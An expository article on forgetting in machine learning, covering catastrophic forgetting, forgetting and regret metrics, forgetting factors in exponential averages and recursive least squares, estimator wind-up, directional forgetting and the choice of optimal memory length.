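# Forgetting and memory decay in online and continual learning

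## What does it mean for a learner to forget?

In machine learning, a model forgets when later updates undo part of what it learned from earlier data. This can happen to any model that keeps learning after its initial training, such as a fraud detector that adjusts to each day's transactions or a language model that a company retrains on its own documents. Engineers sometimes build in forgetting deliberately, because old data can be out of date. Forgetting can also be unintended, as when a system that could do two tasks loses the ability to do one of them.

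Researchers study the problem in two main settings. In online learning, data arrive one item at a time. The learner makes a prediction, sees the true outcome, incurs a loss that depends on its error, and updates before the next item arrives. Each item therefore serves first as a test and then as training data. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, gives the example of a spam filter, which marks each email as spam or valid, receives the correct label, and adjusts the weights it places on particular words. Spammers adapt to the filter, so the theory does not assume that tomorrow's email will resemble today's.

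In continual learning, data usually arrives in larger pieces. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define it as incremental learning from a stream whose distribution changes, where "incremental" means that new knowledge should add to the old and not overwrite it. In the standard version, the learner gets all the data for one task, trains on it for as long as it needs, and moves on to the next. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for such experiments, gives the core constraint as very limited access to data from past tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the example of engineers who want a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car to work in several countries, but can drive the car in only one country at a time. They train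 until the detector works well there, ship the car to the next country, and train again. The detector does the same job throughout, but the scenery changes, and the engineers need to know whether it still works in the first country after training in the last.

If practitioners had all the old data and computing were free, they could retrain the model on everything. Van de Ven and colleagues note that practitioners in industry often do this, although it is very expensive.

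### Forgetting on purpose and by accident

Deliberate forgetting means giving old data less weight because they may no longer describe the present. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) write in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* that whether a loss does harm depends largely on whether the new data contradict the old. In what they call "real drift", the same input now calls for a different answer, as when a phrase that used to mark an email as spam turns up in a bank's genuine newsletters. A learner should not try to preserve both answers. In "virtual drift", new kinds of input appear but every old answer is still correct, so the learner has no reason to give any of them up. This happens when a pedestrian detector moves from city streets to a desert road.

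A learner can have reasons to discard information that nothing contradicts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) also counts forgetting as beneficial when it removes private information from a model or frees capacity for new material.

The update rule alone does not distinguish these cases. For example, a delivery firm predicts how long a trip will take. The first 100 trips take 20 minutes each, then a bridge closes and the next ten take 35 minutes each. A short-memory forecaster that averages only the last ten trips now predicts 35 minutes, while a long-memory forecaster that averages all 110 predicts 21.4. If the bridge stays closed, the short-memory forecaster is exactly right on the next trip and the long-memory forecaster is 13.6 minutes too low. If the bridge reopens before that trip, the short-memory forecaster is 15 minutes too high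 and the long-memory forecaster only 1.4. The past data and the updates are the same either way, so which forecaster is more accurate depends on whether the bridge reopens.

Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2026) assume in *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* that the environment determines what a learner may forget, and they consider it inefficient to preserve concepts that will never return. But a learner rarely knows which concepts will return, and research has tended to favor either forgetting or retention. Streaming machine learning, which focuses on fast adaptation to live data, mostly forgets old concepts and relearns them from scratch if they return. Continual learning prioritizes retention, and Cossu and colleagues point out that its methods suit settings where new tasks extend the old ones without contradicting them.

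A learner needs both plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. The tension between them is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, a phrase that van de Ven and colleagues trace to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work. A model with frozen weights, for example, is perfectly stable but learns nothing further. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) call a failure to learn the new task "intransigence". They measure it as the gap between the learner's accuracy on its newest task and that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. They report that methods that forget less are usually more intransigent.

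In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes a network makes to learn a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one and then on problems involving two. A single round of training on the new problems spoiled its answers to the old ones. Roger Ratcliff found a similar collapse in 1990 in network models of recognition memory. People forget too, but much less, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic.

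The collapse occurs even when the network has enough capacity to learn all the tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. With the tasks shuffled together, the network reached an average accuracy of 0.83 after one pass through the data and 0.89 after five. With the tasks in sequence, the same kind of network reached 0.53 after one pass over each task and 0.43 after five. The extra training on each task lowered the final accuracy because it moved the weights further from values that worked for the earlier tasks.

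### Putting numbers on the loss

Suppose the engineers train their pedestrian detector on pictures from a city, then a forest, then a desert. After each stage, they test it on new pictures from all three places. Half of the pictures contain a pedestrian, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Tested after training in | City pictures | Forest pictures | Desert pictures |
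|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Forest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Desert | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Here a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after the k-th task visit, where a visit is one round of training on a task. The simplest summary is the average of the bottom row, (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90)/3 = 0.78. But Van de Ven and colleagues observe that a model that has forgotten an old task and learned a new one, scoring 0% and 100%, has the same average as a model that remembers the old task but hasn't learned the new one, scoring 100% and 0%.

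Theoretical work often uses the average loss on tasks already seen. If wₖ stands for the model's weights after visit k, and Lₜ for the loss on the task of visit t, then Evron and colleagues define forgetting as

F(k) = (1/k) · [L₁(wₖ) + L₂(wₖ) + … + Lₖ(wₖ)].

With the error rate as the loss, the detector's final figure is (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10)/3 = 0.22. The definition works well in their setting, where the model fits every task perfectly at its turn, so any later loss must come from forgetting. But the detector's accuracy on city pictures never exceeded 0.90, so 0.10 of its 0.40 error there did not come from forgetting.

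Chaudhry and colleagues avoid this by measuring the drop from best past performance. For task j after visit k, forgetting is the highest a(l, j) over all earlier visits l, minus a(k, j). The detector's score on city pictures peaked at 0.90 and ended at 0.60, a drop of 0.30. Its score on forest pictures fell from 0.95 to 0.85, a drop of 0.10. The average forgetting is 0.20, which excludes desert pictures because the detector has only just learned them.

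Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, instead compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy right after training on that task. A negative result means a loss. This gives 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 for the city and 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10 for the forest, an average of −0.15. The two measures differ for the city because training in the forest raised the detector's accuracy on the city from 0.80 to 0.90, before training in the desert lowered it to 0.60. Chaudhry and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, for which their measure gives a loss of 0.3 and backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2.

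Both measures use only endpoints. A retention curve shows what happens between them by plotting how much of an item or task the learner retains against the number of steps since encountering it. Each column of the table, read down from the row where the learner trained on that task, is a short retention curve. The curve's half-life is the number of steps until half of the original amount is left.

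When the score is an accuracy, the amount retained should be measured above chance, because guessing gets some answers right. City accuracy started 0.30 above chance and finished 0.10 above it, so two-thirds of the accuracy above chance was lost, and the half-life lies between one and two further visits. On raw accuracy, 0.60 is still three-quarters of 0.80, so the learner would seem not to have reached its half-life. A half-life also describes the whole curve only when the learner loses the same fraction at every step. Human memory does not follow this pattern. According to *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024), it drops quickly within the first hour and more slowly afterwards. Extrapolating from the first hour would therefore greatly underestimate how much survives.

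Online learning has its own yardstick, regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparison strategy chosen with hindsight. In its plain form the comparison is with a single fixed choice u. If xₜ is the learner's choice in round t and ℓₜ the loss function of that round, then over T rounds

Regret(u) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u).

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. Each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the penalty is the squared difference. Over T rounds, a player who always guesses the average of the previous numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T against the best constant guess, whatever numbers the opponent picks. For 1,000 rounds, that is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the algorithm is called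 "no-regret".

The regret guarantee is useful only if the comparison strategy performs well. If the opponent picks 0 for 500 rounds and then 1 for the next 500, the best constant guess is 0.5, with a total loss of 250. The averaging player's total loss is also about 250, with a regret of less than 1. Yet a player who repeated the last number seen would have had a total loss of little more than 1. For changing environments, theorists therefore use other versions of regret, such as dynamic regret, where the comparison strategy may change between rounds, and discounted regret, where old rounds count for less.

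### What the measures miss

Gains from new learning can hide losses. Suppose the detector had finished with 1.00 on city pictures instead of 0.60. Its forgetting on the city would be −0.10, which offsets the +0.10 on the forest. Average forgetting would then be zero and backward transfer would be +0.05, even though the detector had lost ten points on the forest. Reporting each task separately would show this loss, but gains can also hide losses within a task. If 50 pictures in a test set of 1,000 go from wrong to right and another 50 go from right to wrong, the accuracy stays the same.

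Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, object to performance-based measures, arguing that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in its score. They propose defining forgetting as an inconsistency in the learner's own predictions over time. A score can also drop when a network still holds the knowledge but cannot access it. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this loss of access from the destruction of what the network has learned, which accuracy alone cannot do. The difference is invisible to a user who needs the old task done today, but it could matter a great deal to an engineer deciding whether to retrain from scratch.

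Regret misses forgetting because it scores each prediction only once, when the learner makes it. Suppose a spam filter handles 1,000 emails from each of three offices in turn, and makes 20 mistakes on each office's mail before it stops making errors. Even if a single fixed filter could have sorted all 3,000 emails correctly, 60 mistakes give a regret of only 0.02 per email. By the end, the filter may do no better than guessing on the first office's mail, but this doesn't affect the regret because that mail never came back. Giannini and colleagues find the same gap in test-then-train scoring, which is standard for data streams, and suggest adding separate test sets for the concepts worth keeping.

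Evron and colleagues construct a sequence of regression tasks in which each task closely resembles the one before, but the last is almost unrelated to most of the others. As the sequence gets longer, average regret falls to zero while forgetting rises towards 1, the worst value possible in their setting. When tasks don't overlap at all, training on one doesn't affect performance on the others, so forgetting is zero, but regret is large because nothing learned so far helps with the next task. When a limited set of tasks repeats, in a fixed cycle or at random, both regret and forgetting go to zero, though possibly at different speeds. Here the learner meets its old tasks again, so anything it has forgotten adds to its regret.

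## How does a single memory parameter weight the past?

The delivery firm in the bridge example had two forecasters, one that averaged the last ten trips and one that averaged all 110. An exponentially weighted average falls between them. The learner stores one number, mₜ, and updates it after each new observation yₜ:

mₜ = λmₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ.

Here λ is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Substituting the same formula for mₜ₋₁, then for mₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start gives

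mₜ = (1 − λ)(yₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + λ²yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹y₁) + λᵗm₀.

An observation i steps old therefore has λⁱ times the weight of the newest one. With λ = 0.9, the ten trips since the bridge closed have 65% of the weight, and the forecast is 29.8 minutes. That is 5.2 minutes too low if the bridge stays closed and 9.8 minutes too high if it reopens.

The starting value m₀ fades at the same rate, so with λ = 0.99 it still has 90% of the weight after ten observations. A learner can remove its influence by starting at zero and dividing the result by 1 − λᵗ, the total weight of the observations.

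### Three ways to measure memory

If the newest observation has weight 1, the weights sum to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), which is the memory length, h. Solving λⁿ = 1/2 for n gives the half-life of an observation's weight, ln 2/(−ln λ), or about 0.69h when λ is close to 1.

The effective sample size measures how well the average suppresses noise. Suppose the observations share a true mean and have independent noise of variance σ². A plain average of n observations has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² · (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². Setting the two equal gives

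n = (1 + λ + λ² + …)²/(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = (1 − λ²)/(1 − λ)² = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

| Forgetting factor λ | Memory length h | Half-life | Effective sample size | Share of weight on the last h observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 19 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 199 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 1,999 | 63% |

Authors use similar names for these different quantities. Huang and Pinson (2026) call 1/(1 − λ) the "effective memory size" in *QueryMarket*. In *Beta's memory length in weighted least squares regression*, Willetts uses "memory length" for (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is almost twice as large. The software company MathWorks uses "number of effective observations" for the total weight, though a statistician might expect that phrase to mean the effective sample size. "A memory of 100 observations" could therefore mean that λ is 0.99 or about 0.98.

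The right measure depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to replace an exponential average with an equally noisy sliding window needs a window of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) observations. This window also matches the average age of the data. With λ = 0.9, it holds 19 observations, and the average age is nine steps under both methods. A window of ten would match the total weight, but it would be noisier and more up to date.

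These formulas assume a long history. *Noise-resilient collective order through temporal memory in self-propelled particles* (2026), a physics study of flocking, also covers a buffer that holds only the last M observations. It gives the buffer's effective sample size as (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) multiplied by (1 − λᴹ)/(1 + λᴹ). With λ about 0.951 and M = 21, this is 19.3, compared with 40 for an unlimited history.

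### Windows, restarts and step sizes

Other memory parameters give the weights a different shape. For a simple average, they compare as follows.

| Memory parameter | Weight on an observation i steps old | What the learner stores |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor λ | λⁱ | The current average |
| Sliding window of W | 1 if i is less than W, otherwise 0 | The last W observations |
| Restart every R steps | 1 back to the last restart, 0 before it | A running total and a count |
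| Constant step size η, squared error | (1 − η)ⁱ | The current estimate |

If one trip takes 100 minutes longer than usual, a window of ten raises the forecast by 10 minutes for the next ten trips, and then the effect vanishes. An exponential average with λ = 0.9 also raises the forecast by 10 minutes at first, but the increase then falls to 9 minutes, then 8.1, and reaches 3.5 after ten trips. A window forgets completely, but it requires storing every observation in it. *Online Identification of Time-Varying Systems* (2016) adds that the computation a window requires grows with its length. A learner can reduce this computation by subtracting the contribution of the observation that is leaving, but it must still store that observation until then.

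Periodic restarts need little storage, but the memory length varies. With a restart every ten trips, the number of trips used in the forecast grows from one just after a restart to ten just before the next.

Gradient descent with a constant step size forgets old data even without explicit discounting. For the loss ½(yₜ − m)², a step of size η changes the estimate from m to m + η(yₜ − m), which is an exponential average with λ = 1 − η. If the step size is instead 1/t, the estimate is the plain average of all the data so far, with no forgetting.

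In regression, the forgetting rate also depends on the input. If the learner predicts y as x times a coefficient, each step multiplies the old coefficient by 1 − ηx². With a step size of η = 0.1, inputs of size 1 give λ = 0.9 and a memory length of 10, while inputs of size 0.1 give λ = 0.999 and a memory length of 1,000. The same step size can therefore cause fast forgetting for some features and very slow forgetting for others. Weight decay in neural networks and the decay gates of sequence models also multiply old content by a factor below 1.

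An exponential average can be as good a record of the past as a window. Suppose every observation is 0 or 1 and λ is below 1/2. Each observation then has more weight than all older ones combined, since λ + λ² + … = λ/(1 − λ) is less than 1. With unlimited precision, the learner could therefore recover the entire history from one number. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) proves that, for any window length and any λ below 1/2, a predictor of future rewards that uses exponential traces can do at least as well as one that uses the window. The predictor must respond sharply to small differences in the trace, because an observation m steps old changes the trace only in proportion to λᵐ. The paper also identifies environments where traces are much more efficient than windows.

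### Least squares with a forgetting factor

Most learners estimate several coefficients at once. Suppose the firm predicts a trip's duration from two inputs, the distance in tens of kilometres and the number of stops. If the true coefficients are θ = (12, 5), a ten-kilometre trip with two stops has the input x = (1, 2) and takes 22 minutes.

Recursive least squares fits the coefficients to all past data and updates the fit after each observation. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, set out the version with forgetting. At step t, the learner chooses the θ that minimizes

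Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + λᵗ(θ − θ₀)ᵀA₀(θ − θ₀),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to t. The first part is the squared error, with older errors discounted. The second part pulls the answer towards an initial guess θ₀, with a strength A₀ that fades at the same rate as the data.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Aₜθₜ = bₜ, where

Aₜ = λAₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜᵀ and bₜ = λbₜ₋₁ + xₜyₜ.

Aₜ is the information matrix. It records how much discounted evidence the learner has about each combination of coefficients. Since bₜ₋₁ = Aₜ₋₁θₜ₋₁ and λAₜ₋₁ = Aₜ − xₜxₜᵀ, the equation rearranges to

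θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Aₜ⁻¹xₜ(yₜ − xₜᵀθₜ₋₁).

The learner computes its prediction error, updates the information matrix, and then changes the coefficients by the error times the gain, Aₜ⁻¹xₜ. The more information the learner already has about a coefficient, the less one error can change that coefficient. With a single coefficient and an input that is always 1, the information settles at h and the gain at 1/h = 1 − λ, so the update is again the exponentially weighted average.

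The learner can discard each observation after using it, because Aₜ and θₜ contain everything the next update needs. Goel and colleagues analyze the case where the true coefficients are fixed, the data have no noise and the inputs are varied enough. They show that the error in the coefficients then shrinks like 1/t without forgetting, and at least as fast as λᵗ, up to a constant, with forgetting. They also report that performance is often extremely sensitive to λ, and that engineers typically find values between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. These values correspond to memory lengths from 100 to 10,000.

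The method is still in use: Huang and Pinson apply it to solar power forecasting when each true outcome costs money. Their learner values an outcome by estimating how much it would add to the information matrix, so it will pay more for data about directions where its information has faded.

### When information runs out

At each step, the learner discounts its information in every direction, but a new input adds information only along its own direction. If the inputs stop covering some direction, the old information there decays, nothing replaces it, and the learner becomes very sensitive to noise. Shin and Lee (2020) describe this problem, which engineers call estimator wind-up, in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*.

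Suppose the firm uses λ = 0.99, its coefficients are exactly right, and its information matrix has 100 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. It then makes a long series of ten-kilometre trips without stops, each with input (1, 0). The distance entry stays at 0.99 · 100 + 1 = 100, while the stops entry falls to 100 · 0.99ⁿ after n trips. The next trip has one stop, and traffic delays it by 10 minutes.

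| Non-stop trips beforehand | Information about stops | Gain for the stop coefficient | New estimate of minutes per stop (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0099 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043 | 0.996 | 15.0 |

After 1,000 non-stop trips, the learner attributes almost the whole delay to the stop. If the next trip has four stops, the learner's forecast will be 40 minutes too long.

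The estimate of 5 minutes per stop never changed during the non-stop trips, so a retention test just before the delayed trip would have shown no problem. But the learner had lost the accumulated evidence that would have kept one noisy observation from shifting the estimate too much.

The inverse of the information matrix, P = A⁻¹, is usually called the covariance matrix. It grows without limit during wind-up. For an input of size s that lies entirely in the neglected direction, where the covariance has grown to p, the gain is ps/(λ + ps²). As p grows, the gain approaches 1/s, so smaller inputs can eventually cause larger bursts.

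The problem can occur even when prediction error is low. Goel and colleagues give an example with true coefficients 0.4 and 1.4 in which the two inputs are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the coefficients. Starting from zero, the learner estimates both coefficients as 0.9 and predicts perfectly until the inputs differ. In another of their examples, the inputs cover only six of ten directions, and rounding errors eventually make the estimates diverge even though the data contain no noise.

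### What keeps the covariance bounded

The standard safeguard is a condition on the inputs called persistent excitation. It requires a window length N + 1 and positive numbers α and β such that, in every window of that length, the sum of xxᵀ lies between αI and βI, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, every direction must keep receiving at least a minimum amount of input, and no direction may receive an unlimited amount. Under this condition, Goel and colleagues prove that once the first window has passed, the information in every direction is at least

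λᴺ(1 − λ)α/(1 − λᴺ⁺¹).

With λ = 0.99, windows of ten trips and α = 1, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.096, so the covariance never exceeds about 10.5. This bound is conservative because the proof uses only the latest window. Adding the discounted contributions of all earlier windows gives a long-run minimum of about 9.6, a hundred times higher. Neither calculation applies to the firm's 1,000 non-stop trips, because they provide no information about stops.

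Campi (1994), in *Performance of RLS Identification Algorithms with Forgetting Factor*, extends the analysis to noisy data and drifting coefficients. If the expected size of the covariance matrix stays bounded, so does the mean squared tracking error. Campi derives a critical value of λ above which this condition holds. When inputs carry little information, a longer memory can compensate by accumulating more of them, but it also makes the learner slower to respond to change. The result assumes that every direction has some minimum average input power at all times, and that the dependence between observations vanishes as the time between them grows.

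### Forgetting only where new data arrive

Directional forgetting, an alternative to requiring better inputs, reduces old information only where new data can replace it. In the version by Goel and colleagues, the learner finds the principal directions of its information matrix and measures how much of the latest input lies along each. It applies λ only to directions where that amount exceeds a threshold. With this rule, the firm's information about stops stays at 100 throughout the non-stop trips, and the delayed trip raises the estimate only to 5.1.

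Directional forgetting in effect assumes that whatever the learner has not observed has stayed the same, so this protection slows adaptation if the neglected coefficient has changed. Suppose a new loading procedure raises the true time per stop to 8 minutes during the non-stop trips. Even if the firm could then measure stops in isolation, a learner with information of 100 would need 69 measurements to close half the gap. The learner with wound-up covariance would close nearly all of it with one, though its estimate would also include that measurement's noise.

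Resetting is a compromise. Exponential resetting adds a fixed amount of information at each step:

Aₜ = λAₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)A∞ + xₜxₜᵀ.

In a direction without input, information now decays towards A∞ instead of zero. If the firm sets this floor at 10, the delayed trip after 1,000 non-stop trips raises the estimate by 0.9 minutes, compared with 0.1 under directional forgetting and 10 under uniform forgetting. Covariance resetting replaces the whole matrix at once with a chosen one when some criterion is met. Unlike a full restart, this keeps the current coefficients and discards only the confidence in them.

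Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, put these methods into one framework. The learner subtracts a forgetting matrix Fₜ from its information before adding the new input:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ − Fₜ + xₜxₜᵀ.

Uniform forgetting sets Fₜ = (1 − λ)Aₜ₋₁, while exponential resetting sets Fₜ = (1 − λ)(Aₜ₋₁ − A∞). For fixed coefficients and noise-free data, the framework has four conditions:

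- Forgetting never adds information in any direction.
- The information left after forgetting stays above a positive minimum.
- The covariance stays above a positive minimum, so the learner never stops adapting.
- The inputs are bounded and persistently exciting.

The first two conditions guarantee stability, meaning that a sufficiently small initial error stays small. Adding the fourth makes the error converge to zero, and all four make it converge exponentially fast.

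The theorem shows that any directional forgetting method that meets Lai and Bernstein's four conditions reaches the true coefficients. Tsuruhara and Ito (2025), in *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation*, write that directional forgetting cannot reach them even under persistent excitation, which seems too strong as a general claim. Shin and Lee make the narrower point that directional methods usually converge more slowly, and that some lose the ability to adapt in certain directions. Tsuruhara and Ito's remedy has an inner layer that accumulates past inputs with directional forgetting and an outer layer that applies ordinary exponential forgetting to the accumulated matrix. It needs informative inputs only during one finite period.

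With drift and noise, the error no longer goes to zero, but Lai and Bernstein prove that it eventually stays within a fixed bound. If the inputs are measured exactly, the bound is a constant times

(largest drift per step) + b√β · (largest noise),

where b is the largest covariance remaining after forgetting and β is the largest squared input. Wind-up appears here as a large b, which magnifies the noise. The constant is too loose for choosing λ. With one coefficient, an input of 1 and λ = 0.99, the theorem limits the error to about 2,005 times the drift plus 20 times the noise. Solving the recursion directly gives a worst case of 99 times the drift plus the noise itself, about twenty times smaller.

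### When only some directions drift

Uniform forgetting can discard useful information even when every direction keeps receiving data. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studies a system that chooses which language model's response to show each user and learns from the user's rating. A user who starts to prefer longer answers probably still cares about accuracy, but a learner that discounts everything it has learned must relearn that preference.

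In their argument, total uncertainty is the trace of the inverse information matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). Suppose preferences shift in s of d directions. Uniform forgetting multiplies the uncertainty in every direction by the same factor. If all directions were equally uncertain beforehand, only s/d of the added uncertainty falls in the shifted directions, where the learner needs it. The learner must therefore raise total uncertainty by d/s times the increase it needs in those directions. Adding uncertainty only in the shifted directions would avoid the excess. With d = 128 and an estimated s of about 5, d/s is roughly 25.

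The result depends on that equal starting uncertainty. When the uncertainties differ, the proof guarantees only that the ratio is at least d/(sκ), where κ is the largest uncertainty in any direction divided by the smallest. In two dimensions with one shifted direction, equal uncertainties give a ratio of 2. The ratio is 10 if the shifted direction starts with uncertainty 1 and the other with 9, and about 1.1 if those values are swapped. The comparison also assumes that the ideal learner is given the shifted directions. Because the ratio measures added uncertainty, a ratio of 25 does not imply 25 times as many mistakes.

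PEARL has to infer where preferences have changed. When an error exceeds the user's recent average error, PEARL adds uncertainty along the features of the response it misjudged, up to the level it had before seeing any data. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings from 1,500 people, after reversing the ratings of half of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, PEARL's average reward was 0.641, compared with 0.616 for the same system without the added uncertainty, 0.560 for the best sliding window, and 0.542 for random choice. Uniform discounting with a factor of 0.99 scored 0.06 below PEARL, while a factor of 0.999 did about as well as the version without added uncertainty.

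These results favor selective forgetting, but they don't test the d/s formula directly. The experiment reversed every rating by the affected users, so it did not confine the change to a known number of directions.

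## Which memory length tracks a changing quantity best?

When a learner averages more past observations, its estimate is less noisy but relies more on outdated data. Engineers call the error from outdated data "lag". The best memory length balances lag against noise, and it depends on how the quantity moves. One standard model treats the movement as random, and another only limits how far the quantity can move at each step. In both models, the learner's score depends only on how well it estimates the present value, so old data matter only as evidence about that value.

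### Random change

Suppose the delivery firm's true average trip time, θₜ, follows a random walk. Before each trip it changes by a random amount wₜ, with mean zero and variance q. The recorded time is yₜ = θₜ + vₜ, where the noise vₜ has mean zero and variance r. All the changes and noise terms are independent. The firm uses the exponential average, mₜ = (1 − g)mₜ₋₁ + gyₜ, with gain g = 1 − λ. Let eₜ = mₜ − θₜ be the error after the update. Substituting for yₜ and θₜ gives

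eₜ = (1 − g)(eₜ₋₁ − wₜ) + gvₜ.

The old error, the latest change and the latest noise are independent, so their variances add. After a long run the mean squared error settles at a value V that each update leaves unchanged:

V = (1 − g)²(V + q) + g²r.

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − g)²q + g²r]/[g(2 − g)].

The part with q is the squared lag. The part with r is the noise, and it equals r divided by the effective sample size, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). When g is small,

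V ≈ q/(2g) + gr/2.

Halving the gain doubles the lag term and halves the noise term. The total error is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at g ≈ √(q/r) and gives an error of V ≈ √(qr).

For example, let q = 0.0001 and r = 1, in squared minutes. A single trip typically differs from the current average by a minute, and the average moves by about 0.01 minutes per trip. The best gain is about 0.01, which gives a memory length of about 100 trips and a mean squared error of about 0.01. The forecaster's estimate is then typically off by 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. At this memory length, the errors from drift and noise are roughly equal. Over 100 trips, the average typically drifts by 0.01 · √100 = 0.1 minutes, and averaging 100 trips reduces the noise to 1/√100 = 0.1 minutes.

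| Memory length | Gain | Mean squared error | Share due to lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0531 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0124 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0504 | 99% |

In the small-gain approximation, a memory that is too short or too long by a factor of c multiplies the minimum error by (c + 1/c)/2. A factor of two raises the error by only 25%, while a factor of ten makes it about five times larger. The firm therefore needs only a rough estimate of q/r.

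A wrong memory length is also hard to detect from the forecasts. The noise in each new trip has variance 1 and accounts for most of the forecast error, so a memory ten times too long or too short raises the mean squared error only from 1.01 to about 1.05.

### The exact optimum

The Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity that changes according to a known linear model, and it recalculates the gain at every step. Qian and Zheng (2025), in *Model-free Online Learning for the Kalman Filter*, give the general equations. For a random walk they reduce to a few lines. Let P be the variance of the error just before a new observation. The gain is

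K = P/(P + r).

The observation reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, and the next random step adds q. In the steady state these two effects cancel, so P = (1 − K)P + q. This is a one-dimensional Riccati equation, and it simplifies to P² = q(P + r), with the solution

P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)]/2.

In the example, P is 0.01005 and K is 0.00995. Minimizing the exact formula for V gives the same gain, because setting its derivative to zero leads to g²r = q(1 − g), which is the Riccati equation written in terms of the gain. The exact optimum is therefore λ = 0.99005, a memory length of 100.5 and an error of 0.00995. The approximation √(q/r) is off by half a percent.

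Qian and Zheng note that with Gaussian noise and a known model, the Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of all possible filters. So once the gain has settled, no other use of the trip history can beat an exponential average with the right forgetting factor. The economist John Muth reached this result in 1960 by working backwards from Milton Friedman's assumption that people forecast their income with an exponential average. Muth found that this forecast is best when income follows a random walk plus noise.

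The filter also shows when forgetting should begin. Early on, there is too little data for staleness to matter, so the filter behaves almost like a plain average with no forgetting. If the firm starts with no idea of the average trip time, the gain is 1 at the first trip, about 1/2 at the second, about 1/3 at the third and 0.10 at the tenth. By the hundredth trip it is 0.013, compared with 0.010 for a plain average, and by the two-hundredth it is within 4% of its final value.

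A sliding window tracks this random walk less accurately than an exponential average. With λ = 0.99, the exponential average has the same noise as a window of 199 trips but a smaller squared lag (0.0049 compared with 0.0066), because it puts half its weight on the last 69 trips, while the window puts half on the last 100. The best window, at 173 trips, has an error of 0.0115, about 16% above the optimum.

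Sadiki, Triki and Slock, in *Window Optimization Issues in Recursive Least-Squares Adaptive Filtering and Tracking*, find the same ordering for recursive least squares. They show that exponential weights are the best of all windows on past data when each coefficient follows a first-order autoregression, meaning that it equals a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. A random walk is the limiting case where the fraction is 1. For another type of drift, a hybrid of the exponential and rectangular windows beat both. The rectangular window does better when the learner can wait for later data and estimate a past value from observations on both sides of it, which a forecaster can't do.

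### Several coefficients

Recursive least squares has the same trade-off. In 1993 Lei Guo, Lennart Ljung and Pierre Priouret proved that its squared tracking error is of order

μ + γ²/μ,

where μ = 1 − λ and γ measures the speed at which the coefficients change. Their result requires inputs that keep covering every direction. The first term is noise and the second is lag. The sum is smallest at μ = γ, where the error is of order γ. In the trip-time example γ corresponds to √q = 0.01, so this rule gives the same memory length of 100.

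*OpenTwin* (2026) applies this calculation to a simulated copy of a mobile phone network, which recursive least squares keeps in line with the real one. In this setting, the best value of 1 − λ is proportional to the drift divided by the noise, and the smallest error bound is proportional to their product.

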